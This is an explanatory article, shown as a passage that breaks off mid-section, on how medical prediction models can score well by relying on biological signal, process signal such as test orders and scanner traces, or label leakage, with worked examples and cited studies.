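# Biological signal, process signal and label leakage in medical prediction models

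## Why a good test score does not show what a model has learned

A medical prediction model is a computer program that takes in information about a patient, such as an X-ray or a health record, and returns a probability. Diagnostic models estimate whether the patient has a condition now, and prognostic models estimate whether something will happen later, such as kidney failure or death in hospital. Older models are statistical formulas with a few inputs, such as age and some laboratory results. Many newer models are neural networks, which are programs with very many adjustable values that can take in a whole image or the records of a whole hospital stay.

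Developers train such a model on past cases for which the answer is already on file. They give each case a label, which is the recorded answer the model should reproduce, such as "fracture" or "died in hospital". A training procedure then repeatedly adjusts the model's values to bring its outputs closer to the labels. Nobody specifies what a fracture looks like, so any pattern in the input that goes along with the label can become part of the finished model. A pattern that the model uses is called a cue. A crack in the bone can be a cue, but so can a smudge that one scanner leaves on its pictures, if that scanner is in the emergency department, where most of the fractures come in.

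A model that relies on the smudge can be accurate, often highly accurate, for a reason its makers did not intend. How much this matters depends on where the cue comes from and what the hospital does next, neither of which is measured by the usual test of a model.

### Held-out tests and the AUC

Before training a model, developers set aside some of their cases, often at random. After training, they run the model on these held-out patients and compare its outputs with the labels. The model cannot score well by memorising these patients because it was not trained on them. Internal validation uses test patients from the same population as the training cases, while external validation uses patients from another place, period or setting.

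The most common score is the AUC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve" (some papers write AUROC). It is the chance that the model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen patient who has the condition than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.0. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) works through the example of a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. The test data include 434 women with a malignant tumour and 460 with a benign one, which makes about 200,000 possible pairs. The model ranks 91% of these pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.91.

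The AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients. If every one of those probabilities were divided by 100, the AUC would stay at 0.91, even though a woman who almost certainly has cancer would fall below any sensible threshold for major surgery. The AUC also does not account for how much worse one kind of mistake is than another, which is why Van Calster and colleagues hold that no AUC value is high enough to make a model "useful". More importantly here, the AUC is calculated only from the outputs and the labels, so two models that give the same outputs get the same AUC, whatever cue each relies on.

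### What else is in a record or an image

Medical records contain many patterns besides physiology that a model can rely on. Hospital staff write the records to treat patients and bill for the treatment, and the records become training data only later. The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists what else the data reflect: workflows, acquisition devices, institutional practices, coding conventions, and patterns in what is missing.

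The record of a blood test includes the result and the time at which staff drew the sample. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) treats the result as a physiological signal and the timing as mainly an operational one. In the US Department of Veterans Affairs records it uses, most patients have a broad routine panel of tests in the morning. The panel includes creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Patients who need closer watching may have extra samples taken at other hours, often for a smaller panel. A creatinine test at three in the morning therefore suggests, whatever its result, that someone was worried about the patient.

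X-ray images also carry information about how a hospital works, though they seem to show little besides the body. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) trained networks on 17,587 hip X-rays. Using only the pixels, the networks predicted fracture, 5 patient traits and 14 facts about how the hospital had handled the case, all better than chance. The AUC was 0.78 for fracture, 0.79 for whether the X-ray order was marked "priority", and 1.00 for the model of the scanner.

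A model can predict the label from the dimensions of an image file alone. In *Label leakage through file headers*, Toufah, Saad and El Hafidi (2026) tested public collections of mammograms with classifiers that were deliberately given very little information. One received only the width, height, megapixel count and aspect ratio of each file. In a Saudi collection, it separated mammograms that radiologists had graded as suspicious from those they had graded as normal with an average AUC of 0.979. No image size occurred in both groups. Resizing all the images to the same dimensions only partly fixed the problem, since a classifier given four crude measures of sharpness and contrast still reached an AUC of 0.847.

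### Chance patterns and real ones

Relying on the cues just described is different from overfitting, and the difference matters because held-out testing protects well against overfitting but hardly at all against these cues.

An overfit model relies on patterns that exist in the training cases by chance. Suppose that among 200 training patients, those born on a Tuesday had more fractures. A flexible enough model can learn this pattern, which raises its score on the training cases. The pattern is absent in the next 200 patients from the same hospital, so the score falls and the developers can tell that the model is overfit. Training on more patients also helps, because chance patterns tend to weaken as the number of patients grows.

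A patient's serial number can predict a diagnosis even though it contains no medical information. Toufah and colleagues gave a classifier only the serial number from each patient's identifier in one part of a Chinese mammography collection, and it predicted malignancy in held-out patients with an AUC of 0.9926. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2024) describes one way such a link can arise. Someone collects mostly positive cases from one source and mostly negative cases from another, then numbers the patients source by source. In that case, the link between number and label holds in both the training and held-out data, and testing on a larger sample of the same collection would only confirm it.

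Cross-validation does not show whether a model relies on traces of how a hospital acquired its data. In cross-validation, developers divide the cases into several parts and use each part once as the test set. Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, point out that these traces fall equally into all the parts, so a model can use them to score better in every round. Across X-rays, CT scans, heart tracings, lung sounds and discharge notes, their models had an average AUC of 0.87 on held-out data from the source and 0.68 on data from elsewhere. Unintended cues may not explain the whole drop, because hospitals also differ in their patients and in how they define a label. But ordinary overfitting to the training patients cannot explain the drop, because it would also have lowered the score on the held-out source data.

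### What "shortcut" covers and what it misses

Such a cue is usually called a shortcut, and the usual definition comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020). The paper's toy example is a network that has to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve the task, because the network can go by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. Testing on held-out pictures with the same layout cannot show which rule the network learned. A simple network trained on these pictures learned to use position, and it did no better than guessing once the experimenters moved the objects.

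On this account, a shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training data and on held-out data with the same make-up, but fails on systematically different data where the intended rule would still work.

The rule a model learns can depend on chance. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions of a network that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. The versions differed only in their random starting point and in which of three standard building blocks they used, and all scored between 34.59 and 36.61 on the main measure. When the researchers altered operational information in the test data, such as the time of day, they found that the versions differed in how much they depended on it, which the ordinary scores had not shown.

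The definition by Geirhos and colleagues has a gap, at least for medical use. It requires a failure, which appears only in data where the cue no longer predicts the label. Inside one health system, such data may never exist. If staff always take the portable scanner to the sickest patients, the scanner's mark will keep predicting sickness in every new batch of test patients, even though the designers never intended the model to use it. External data may not reveal the problem either. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, a study of detection from chest X-rays, warns that the same undesirable cue may be present in both the internal and the external data, in which case the model will pass the external test too.

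The other half of the definition, the intention, is no more precise. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". Medical researchers use the word "shortcut" for very different things. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) lists scanner artefacts and hospital workflows among the sources of shortcuts, but in one of its experiments the unwanted cue is the patient's sex, which is a fact about the body. Lasko and colleagues dislike the word because it suggests cheating. They argue that the algorithm has no access to what its designers wanted, and that human experts use the same sort of information, as when a radiologist wants to know who ordered the film and why.

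### Where a cue comes from

Whether a cue counts as a "shortcut" depends on what people intended the model to learn and how they tested it. To predict how a cue will fail, we need to know where it comes from, and Lasko and colleagues' causal diagram is more useful for that than the label.

The diagram centres on a chain in which causes lead to a condition and the condition leads to effects. In a heart attack, the condition is the sudden death of heart muscle. The causes include narrowed arteries and a clot that blocks one of them, and the effects include chest pain, breathlessness and enzymes that leak from the dying muscle into the blood. Clinicians can seldom see these links directly. Instead they have observations, meaning laboratory results, images, medication records, billing codes and notes. Whether an observation exists depends on decisions to observe (which test, and when), which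 people base on the patient's state, earlier observations and local habit. The remaining element is the site, by which Lasko and colleagues mean a place and a time, so the same hospital some years later counts as another site. Site affects how common the causes are among local patients, which tests doctors order, and which instruments produce the results.

A model receives only the observations *O*, not the true causes *C* and effects *E* of the label *Y*. Given *C* and *E*, the label is independent of the site *T*, so P(*Y* | *C*, *E*) is the same at every site. But P(*Y* | *O*) can differ between sites. A powerful enough model can learn that, at a particular hospital, the label is related to which machine took the image or whether a test was done on a weekend.

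Three kinds of cue follow.

- **Biological signal** is a cue linked to the label through the patient's body: the condition, its causes or its effects.
- **Process signal** is a cue linked to the label through what the care system did: who had a test, when, on which machine and with what treatment.
- **Label leakage** is a cue that carries the label itself, or information that exists only because somebody already knew or suspected the answer.

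Lasko and colleagues class leakage as an error in setting up the experiment, in which the training data contain information that will be missing when the model is in use. The diagram has no separate arrow for it. Only information that exists by prediction time, the moment when a clinician would consult the model, is legitimate.

### A toy hospital

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have a certain condition, and three models that each rely on a single yes/no cue. The first detects a tissue change that the condition causes. The second detects the mark that a portable scanner leaves on its images, and staff mostly use that scanner for patients who seem too ill to move. The third detects a billing code that clerks enter after the diagnosis, with some omissions and errors. Each cue is present in 80% of patients with the condition and 10% of those without it, so the same table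 describes the results of all three models.

| | Cue present | Cue absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the condition | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Does not have it | 90 | 810 | 900 |

Sensitivity, the share of sick patients the model flags, is 80 out of 100, or 80%. Specificity, the share of well patients it does not flag, is 810 out of 900, or 90%.

The AUC compares every sick patient with every well one, which gives 90,000 pairs. In 64,800 of them (72%), only the sick patient has the cue, so the model ranks the pair correctly. In 1,800 (2%), only the well patient has it, so the model ranks the pair incorrectly. The remaining 23,400 (26%) are ties, because both patients have the cue or neither does. By the usual convention a tie counts as half, so the AUC is 0.72 + 0.13 = 0.85. Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, proves that for any yes/no cue this AUC equals the average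 of sensitivity and specificity, here (0.80 + 0.90) / 2. If ties counted as zero, all three models would still have the same AUC, 0.72.

Other scores are also the same for all three models. Each model has an accuracy of 89%, and 80 of the 170 patients it flags are sick. These scores are all calculated from the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, which are identical across the models. New patients from the same hospital will produce about the same proportions, with some random variation.

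Real diagnostic codes can leak the outcome just as the billing code does. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained to predict death in hospital using only diagnostic codes that become final after discharge. These models reached AUCs of about 0.97 on held-out patients. Someone can tell the toy hospital's three models apart only by knowing how the tissue change, the scanner mark and the code got into the data, or by waiting until the hospital changes its scanning rules or its doctors start to act on the flags.

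## Biological signal, including what human experts cannot see

The toy hospital's tissue-change model relied on the simplest kind of biological signal, an effect of the condition on the body. Other biological signals are less closely related to the condition, but every biological signal would still be associated with it if the hospital examined everyone in the same way, at the same hour and on the same machine.

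On a hip X-ray, the crack in the bone is an effect of the fracture. Thin bone is a cause, or at least a risk factor, because it breaks more easily. The X-ray may also show calcium in the walls of the thigh arteries, which neither causes the fracture nor results from it. But arteries calcify and bones thin with age, so the two often occur in the same patients. Calcified arteries are a travelling trait here, meaning a feature of the body that accompanies the condition because both have a common cause.

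An X-ray from the day before the fall would have shown the same thin bone and the same arteries, but no crack. A model that uses only biological signal can therefore score well without detecting the injury.

### Prior probability and evidence of a finding

Age and sex are facts about the body, so a model that estimates them from an image is using biological signal. They supply a prior probability, which is how likely the condition is in patients of the same age and sex before anyone has looked for it in this patient.

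Suppose a hospital X-rays the hips of 1,000 patients under 60, of whom 20 have a fracture, and 1,000 patients over 80, of whom 200 do. A model that recognises only the age group, and flags everyone over 80, catches 200 of the 220 fractures (91%). It correctly leaves 980 of the 1,780 patients without a fracture unflagged (55%). Its AUC is the average of these two rates, 0.73. Among the over-80s alone, its AUC is 0.5 because it gives them all the same score.

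Bayes' rule separates the starting point from the evidence:

odds after seeing the cue = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the share of patients with the condition who have the cue, divided by the share of patients without the condition who have it. Suppose a crack, or a shadow that looks like one, appears on 90% of X-rays with a fracture and 5% of those without. The ratio is then 18, so the crack multiplies a patient's starting odds, which depend on age, by 18. For a patient over 80, the odds rise from 200:800, or 0.25, to 4.5, a probability of 82%. For a patient under 60, they rise from 20:980 to about 0.37, a probability of 27%.

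In practice, a doctor who uses the age-only flag may count age twice. The flag has a likelihood ratio of about 2 across the 2,000 patients. If a doctor already knows that a patient is over 80 and starts from an estimate of 20%, applying that ratio raises the estimate to 34%. It should stay at 20%, because the flag adds no new information.

Age is still a good cue for a forecast. If the label is a heart attack within five years, there may be no lesion to find yet, but age can help predict which patients will do worse.

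Networks trained only to diagnose pick up age when it helps. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* describes an experiment on chest X-rays labelled for effusion, which is fluid around the lungs. Patients with effusion were on average 51.3 years old and those without it 48.2. The researchers widened that gap to 11.2 years by dropping mostly older patients without effusion and younger patients with it. Networks trained on the altered data represented age more strongly. That alone does not show that the networks used age to decide. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) points to work in which networks encoded such attributes without using all of them for the main task.

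### Age, sex and blood pressure from the retina

Doctors photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to look for eye disease. They do not normally expect to learn the patient's sex from the photograph. *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2017), by a team at Google and its sister company Verily, showed that a neural network could. The team trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients in UK Biobank, a research study of British volunteers, and EyePACS, a mostly American screening service for diabetic eye disease. They tested the networks on 12,026 other patients from UK Biobank and 999 from EyePACS.

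The AUC was 0.97 for sex in both groups, and 0.71 for current smoking. For quantities, the researchers compared the network's average error with the error from guessing the group's mean for everyone.

| Quantity | Network's average error | Error from guessing the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Age, UK Biobank | 3.26 years | 7.06 years |
| Age, EyePACS | 3.42 years | 8.48 years |
| Systolic blood pressure | 11.35 mmHg | 14.57 mmHg |
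| Diastolic blood pressure | 6.42 mmHg | 7.83 mmHg |
| Body mass index | 3.29 | 3.62 |
| HbA1c (long-term blood sugar) | 1.39 points | 1.67 points |

The network predicted age impressively well, but its estimates of systolic pressure were about 3 mmHg closer than a guess, and its predictions accounted for only 9% of the variation in blood sugar.

Poplin and colleagues also trained a network to predict heart attacks and other major cardiovascular events within five years. Its AUC was 0.70, compared with 0.72 for SCORE, a standard European risk calculator. Age alone and systolic blood pressure alone each reached 0.66, and with only 150 events in the test group, the margins of error overlap. A network that only estimated age and blood pressure from the photograph might have done about as well, so the result is weak evidence for any further sign of heart disease in the eye.

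The team made heat maps of the image regions that mattered to each prediction. Ophthalmologists reviewed 100 images for each task without knowing which prediction the maps belonged to. The maps tended to highlight blood vessels for age, smoking and systolic pressure, and the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, for sex. For body mass index, they were diffuse or highlighted the circular edge of the picture. The maps came from smaller networks, not the ones that produced the main results. Even a map of the right network may not show which feature the network used within a region. *Mask of Truth*, which tested networks on images with parts blanked out, warns that a network may rely on the correct region of a retinal photograph but the wrong feature within it.

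In 2020, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues noted in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had yet reproduced the result for sex. A year later, *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* reported 86.5% accuracy on UK Biobank photographs and 78.6% on 252 photographs from an eye hospital. Much of the drop came from eyes with disease at the fovea, the centre of sharp vision. Accuracy was 69.4% in those eyes and 85.4% in healthy eyes. In 2026, *The German National Cohort* described networks that predicted age, sex and blood pressure from photographs from a different country about as well as Poplin and colleagues' networks had. These results leave little doubt that the photographs contain the information. The features that indicate age are better understood than those that indicate sex, which *Association between fundus sex index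 and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, also from 2026, describes as still elusive.

### Pain in the knee

Radiologists grade osteoarthritis of the knee from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, based on visible damage to the joint. The grade explains pain poorly, and Black patients in the United States report more pain than other patients with the same grade. Either their knees are worse in ways the scale doesn't measure, or the extra pain comes from outside the knee, such as from stress.

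Researchers tried to decide between these explanations, according to slides from the National Academies. They took X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a US study of people with knee osteoarthritis or at high risk of it. They trained a network on the pain that patients reported, rather than on the radiologist's grade of severity. They then tested it on 1,295 patients whose X-rays were not in the training data.

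On a 100-point pain scale, Black patients scored 10.6 points worse than other patients. Adjusting for the radiologist's grade reduced this gap by 9%, to 9.7 points, while adjusting for the network's score reduced it by 43%, to 6.1 points. The network's score also accounted for more of the gaps in pain by income and education than the grade did. However, the score explained only 16% of the variation in pain between individual patients, and the grade 10%.

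A network could get this result by recognising race or poverty in the X-ray and predicting more pain accordingly. However, the score still predicted pain among patients of the same race and income group. The researchers also found no sign that it depended on the recruitment site. Ordinary radiographic features accounted for 73% of the variation in the score. When the researchers removed all Black patients from the training data, the network's advantage over the grade in explaining the racial gap fell by about half.

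A later experiment on the same collection of X-rays showed that the inference in the slides, that pain is in the knee and not in the head if a knee image predicts it, does not hold as a general rule.

### Beer, refried beans and health insurance

Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether people avoided beer or refried beans. *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, published by the researchers' own institution, Dartmouth Health, reports surprisingly good accuracy on both. The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, and Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* puts their number at more than 25,000.

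ZME Science gives the accuracy as 63% for beans and 73% for beer. These figures mean little unless we know how many participants avoid each item. If 60% avoid beans, a program that always answers "avoids" is right 60% of the time.

Nobody thinks that eating beans changes how a knee looks on an X-ray. Hill and his colleagues point to differences between X-ray machines and clinical sites to explain the predictions, and they found that a network could even learn the year an X-ray was taken. When they stopped it from using one such cue, it learned another that it had previously ignored. Some of the signal may still have come from the body, because beer drinking varies with age and sex, and so do knees. In that case, the network would have detected signs of age or sex in the knee rather than an effect of beer.

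Health insurance is a harder case, because poverty does affect the body. Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types*, trained networks to tell patients with public insurance from patients with private insurance. They used only frontal chest X-rays labelled "no finding" from patients under 65, since nearly all older Americans have public insurance. The best network reached an AUC of 0.70 on 36,255 images from a Boston hospital and 0.68 on 6,261 from Stanford. When it was trained on randomly shuffled insurance labels, its AUC fell to 0.50.

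Chen and colleagues argue that the signal probably lies in the patients' physiology, shaped by nutrition, stress and other illness. Their two main reasons are that age, sex and race together predicted insurance with an AUC of only 0.59, and that the strongest result came from a single hospital, where differences between hospitals cannot help the model. But the 0.59 may understate how well age predicts insurance, because the researchers sorted age into three broad bands, and a network can estimate it much more finely. An earlier paper, *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020), reached an AUC of 0.70 for insurance, and its heat maps centred on bone edges and joints, which suggested that the network was using age. Staff at a single hospital also take X-rays in different ways. The Boston images included both back-to-front views and front-to-back views, which staff often take of patients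 who cannot stand.

The public group included people under 65 on Medicare, who generally qualify through disability or kidney failure. A network could separate some of them from privately insured patients by signs of long-term illness that the "no finding" label does not cover. That signal would be biological, but it would reflect illness rather than insurance itself. Chen and colleagues accept that differences in positioning, exposure or calibration remain plausible explanations.

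### Race from X-rays

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, a task radiologists generally believed was almost impossible. The researchers treat race as a social, political and legal construct, not a biological category. The networks' AUC was 0.94 to 0.99 on chest X-rays from the same source as the training data, and 0.91 to 0.98 on chest X-rays from another hospital. Networks also succeeded on CT scans, mammograms, and X-rays of the neck and hand.

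To look for an explanation, the researchers tested whether simpler information about the patients was enough to make the same predictions, and whether the networks still worked on X-rays that lacked an obvious possible cue.

| Input to the model | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Body mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Diagnoses alone | up to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |
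| Chest X-rays with no disease finding | 0.94 |
| Chest X-rays with the brightest areas, such as bone, clipped | 0.94–0.96 |

The networks also kept this ability when the team degraded the images. They remained above chance at a resolution of 4 × 4 pixels, and they performed well after a filter had removed the broad shapes and left a picture that the team's radiologists could not recognise as an X-ray. They usually did almost as well with one ninth of an image as with the whole. They still performed well when the team trained them on images from a single machine or hospital location.

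These controls rule out the simplest explanations, but not all of them. Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge that clipping the brightest pixels may leave some bone behind, and that a combination of many weak features could be partly responsible. Training on data with equal disease patterns across groups gave an AUC of 0.75, well below the other chest X-ray results. They write that in two of the collections all patients went through the same locations and processes, "presumably independently of race". Much depends on that presumption, because patients imaged on the same machine can be there for very different reasons.

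The results for heart ultrasound were different. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks could predict age and sex from ultrasound videos, and that both abilities carried over to another institution. Race prediction was less accurate and carried over poorly. The experiments suggested that the networks were estimating race from other characteristics that differ between the groups. This is evidence against assuming that any image of the body reveals race, but it does not refute the X-ray result, because ultrasound is a different kind of image. The source of the cue in chest X-rays remains unknown.

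### From "experts cannot see it" to "new biology"

Before concluding from results like these that an image contains biology medicine has missed, researchers need to check whether experts really cannot see the cue, whether the model really predicts well, and whether the cue is biological.

Experts often cannot see a signal because nobody has learned to look for it. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* cites evidence that ophthalmologists do no better than chance at telling sex from a retina, but Dieck and colleagues were responding to a paper that proposed retinal features people could use to do so. More importantly, the fact that experts cannot see a cue does not show where it comes from. In the Saudi collection, suspicious and normal mammograms differed faintly in sharpness, which is no easier for a radiologist to notice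 than an undiscovered sign of disease.

The most reliable finding is usually that the model predicts well, provided that it was tested on new patients and its score beats a sensible baseline. This shows that the image contains information about the label. That information may not have come from the body, because an X-ray also depends on the machine and the person who set it up.

The argument leaves out artefacts, which are patterns that the instrument or the processing helps to create and that can still predict well. The philosopher Cameron Buckner adds this category in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), objecting to sorting every pattern into signal or noise. A lens flare in a photograph, for example, helps to locate a light source, although nothing in the scene has the flare's shape. Buckner also describes cycling in Germany, where sunlight flickering through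 the trees of one forest reliably brought on a visual migraine. Buckner had none elsewhere in the country, so the migraine's shimmering pattern was a perfect sign of riding through that forest on a sunny day, even though it was not a feature of the forest.

Buckner is equally wary of the opposite mistake, dismissing whatever people cannot perceive. Some birds have an extra type of colour receptor, so they may see strong, real contrasts in plumage that looks drab to us. What counts as an artefact also depends on the purpose. A trace left by a scanner is a nuisance to someone studying bones, but it is what an engineer checking the scanner is looking for.

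One of Buckner's remedies is to investigate the same question with many different methods and trust the results that recur. In medical imaging, this works only if the researchers vary the suspected source of error. Chen and colleagues used three different types of network, and all three predicted patients' insurance better than chance. This makes it unlikely that the result came from a quirk of one network, but all three would also detect the same scanner trace if it were in the images. Buckner's other remedy is intervention. For example, migraine medicine changes the shimmer that a migraine adds to a person's view of a forest, but not the forest itself. The equivalent for retinal images would be to treat patients' high blood pressure and see whether the network's estimates fall. Buckner adds that requiring this in every case might be too strict, and for age or sex it is impossible.

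Even a cue that comes from the body may only be a new way to detect something doctors already know. For example, a model can predict heart attacks from a retinal photograph largely because the photograph reveals the patient's age.

### What supports a biological reading

A plausible mechanism is some evidence that a signal is biological. High blood pressure damages retinal vessels in ways doctors already recognise, and the heart changes shape with age, so it is not very surprising that networks can estimate blood pressure from the retina and age from the heart. But people can think of a mechanism for almost anything, so a plausible one is weak evidence on its own. Chen and colleagues, for example, suggest that bone density, soft tissue and blood vessels carry the insurance signal, but they measured none of them.

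A dose-response relation is harder to find than a difference between two groups, because the prediction has to rise with the quantity being measured. In UK Biobank, the network's estimate of systolic pressure rose steadily with the measured value up to about 150 mmHg and then levelled off. Process signal can produce a similar gradient, because staff bring the portable scanner more often for sicker patients. That explanation is less likely in UK Biobank, which used one model of retinal camera.

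A signal that persists across machines and care settings is even more likely to be biological, if the settings really differ. The retinal estimates of age held up on EyePACS photographs from several makes of camera, although the training data had also included EyePACS photographs. Race recognition from chest X-rays passes this test more convincingly than most results, though its source is still unclear. An unwanted cue can be present at both the training and test hospitals, as noted in the study of COVID-19 detection. Matching patients on recorded details of their care, as in the hip-fracture study, is a more direct test of whether a signal is biological.

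The most persuasive support comes from outcomes that were measured separately and not used in training. *Deep learning aging marker from retinal images*, from 2026, estimated age to within 2.85 years on average. People whose retinas looked older or younger than their actual age differed in their rates of cardiovascular disease, cancer and death. The gap between estimated and actual age was also associated with genetic variants in pathways relevant to ageing. A quirk of the camera might help a network guess someone's age, but there is no obvious reason for it to correlate with genes the person has had since conception.

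The knee-pain score also has support of this kind, unlike the predictions about beans. Among patients who reported the same pain at the start, those whose score was one standard deviation worse had 1.5 times the odds of severe pain at later visits. The score also predicted which knees would later get a worse grade from the radiologists. The researchers could not say which features of the knee the network was using.

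## Process signal: traces of how patients were tested, treated and imaged

Process signal, unlike biological signal, would disappear if a hospital tested, imaged and treated every patient the same way. It exists because staff treat patients differently, often for reasons related to the label. A doctor who is worried about a patient orders more tests, orders them sooner and marks them as urgent. These actions leave traces in records and images, and a model can learn which labels the traces tend to go with.

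### From a suspicion to a cue

*Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* gives an example for a model that predicts whether a patient in intensive care will deteriorate within 12 hours. At 09:00, the team suspects that a patient is getting worse and sends blood to be tested for lactate, which tends to build up when tissues are short of oxygen. At 09:05, the model's input already includes the test order. At 11:00, the team starts a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. A model could therefore raise the alarm almost two hours before the treatment just by detecting the team's suspicion.

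The order goes on record whatever the result. It also exists at prediction time, so using it isn't leakage in the ordinary sense. In *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) likewise treat such an order as valid information for a model, but point out that it may not exist until a clinician has noticed something.

The patient's condition affected this cue only by worrying the team enough that somebody ordered a lactate test. The same patient might have had no order if the ward had been short of staff that morning. The order would carry no information in a hospital that required the test for everyone.

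Cues like these often influenced the intensive-care model's alerts more than any measurement of the patient did. In 42% of the alerts, the largest contribution came from information about the record, usually the time since admission. In another 23%, it came from the absence of a measurement, usually lactate.

Much the same happens with images. A doctor in an emergency department suspects a broken hip and marks the X-ray order "priority", and a technician takes the picture on the department's own machine. This is how a scanner's smudge, as in the earlier example, becomes correlated with fractures.

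Process signal has sources besides suspicion. Lasko and colleagues point out that whether and when an observation is made can depend on whether the patient chose to seek care, came by ambulance or happened to see a particular clinical team. Opening hours, staff shifts and payment rules matter too.

### Informative presence

Statisticians call part of this phenomenon informative presence, meaning that the presence or absence of a measurement is itself evidence about the patient's health. Sisk, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Informative presence and observation in routine health data*, illustrate it with two patients. One has a single blood pressure reading, taken when the pressure was at its highest. The other has no readings, because the pressure stayed normal and nobody saw a need to measure it. The second patient's missing readings are therefore weak evidence of good health.

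Sisk and colleagues use a separate term, informative observation, for the timing and frequency of repeated measurements. In their intensive care example, staff measured one patient's blood sugar far more often than another's, probably because the first patient's was higher and less stable.

Sicker patients can have much more data in their records than healthy ones. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic services, using the scale on which anaesthetists grade patients' general health. Severely ill patients (class 4) had about five times as many days with laboratory results as healthy patients (class 1), and almost seven times as many days with medication orders. A researcher who keeps only patients with plenty of data will therefore end up with a sicker group than the hospital's patients as a whole.

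Developers can use informative presence deliberately by adding a "missing indicator" to a model. Suppose the model predicts death in intensive care from blood pressure (*Z*), which staff record for everyone, and bilirubin (*X*), a liver test that only some patients have. A simple version is:

log-odds of death = β₀ + β₁*X* + β₂*Z* + γ*R*

Here *R* is 1 if staff measured bilirubin and 0 otherwise, and developers fill in a typical value of *X* for patients without a result. The weight β₁ reflects what the result adds to the prediction, and γ reflects what knowing whether the test was done adds. Of the 36 methods papers that Sisk and colleagues reviewed, 24 used an indicator like *R* or a summary such as the number of tests in the past day.

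Recording which values are missing often improves predictions. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025) found that these missing indicators generally predicted bloodstream infections from central lines (tubes placed in large veins) better than several ways of estimating the missing values. In *Prediction of postoperative infections by strategic data imputation and explainable machine learning*, the most important predictor on the first day after surgery was whether anyone had requested a creatinine test. The level of creatinine, a kidney marker, is not an obvious sign of infection. The researchers interpret the request as a sign that a clinician suspected one.

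*Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs* (2026) measured how much clinical values add to a model that already uses process signal. It used data from two hospital systems, released by the organisers of a 2019 public contest on predicting sepsis. On held-out patients, a model that received only the hour of the patient's stay had an AUC of 0.728. Adding the number of measurements raised it to 0.761, and adding the clinical values as well raised it to 0.779.

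The gain from adding the values depends on what information the model already has. If staff measure more when the values look bad, the counts already contain some of the information in the values. The small gain means that a good score on this task is poor evidence that a model has learned physiology, although the patients' physiology could still have mattered to their outcomes.

### Why the result and the order are hard to separate

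Deleting the missing indicators from a table of laboratory results can leave process signal in the results themselves, because the computer still needs some entry for patients who never had the test. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four patients. Two have lactate results, 4.2 and 1.1. The other two had no test, so the analyst enters −1. Since no real lactate can be negative, the results column also records exactly who had the test.

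Shahin and colleagues also prove that if the decision to order a test depends on the quantity the test measures, the data cannot show how that quantity was distributed among untested patients. As a result, there is no unique way to divide the predictive information between the result and the order.

Suppose a hospital has 800 patients without a lactate test, 40 of whom die. All 800 may have had normal lactate, or 100 may have had high lactate, including 30 of those who died. The records would be identical in both cases, with 800 blanks and 40 deaths. But testing everyone would have revealed much of the risk in the second case and none in the first. More records of the same kind would not help distinguish the two cases.

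Researchers can still compare how well recorded results and recorded timing predict an outcome, but the comparison doesn't cleanly separate biological signal from process signal.

### Laboratory tests in two Boston hospitals

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, made this comparison for 272 kinds of laboratory test. They used the records of 669,452 patients who visited two large Boston hospitals between July 2005 and July 2006, and checked whether each patient was still alive in July 2009. For each patient and kind of test, they picked one test from that year at random, along with the previous test of the same kind if there was one.

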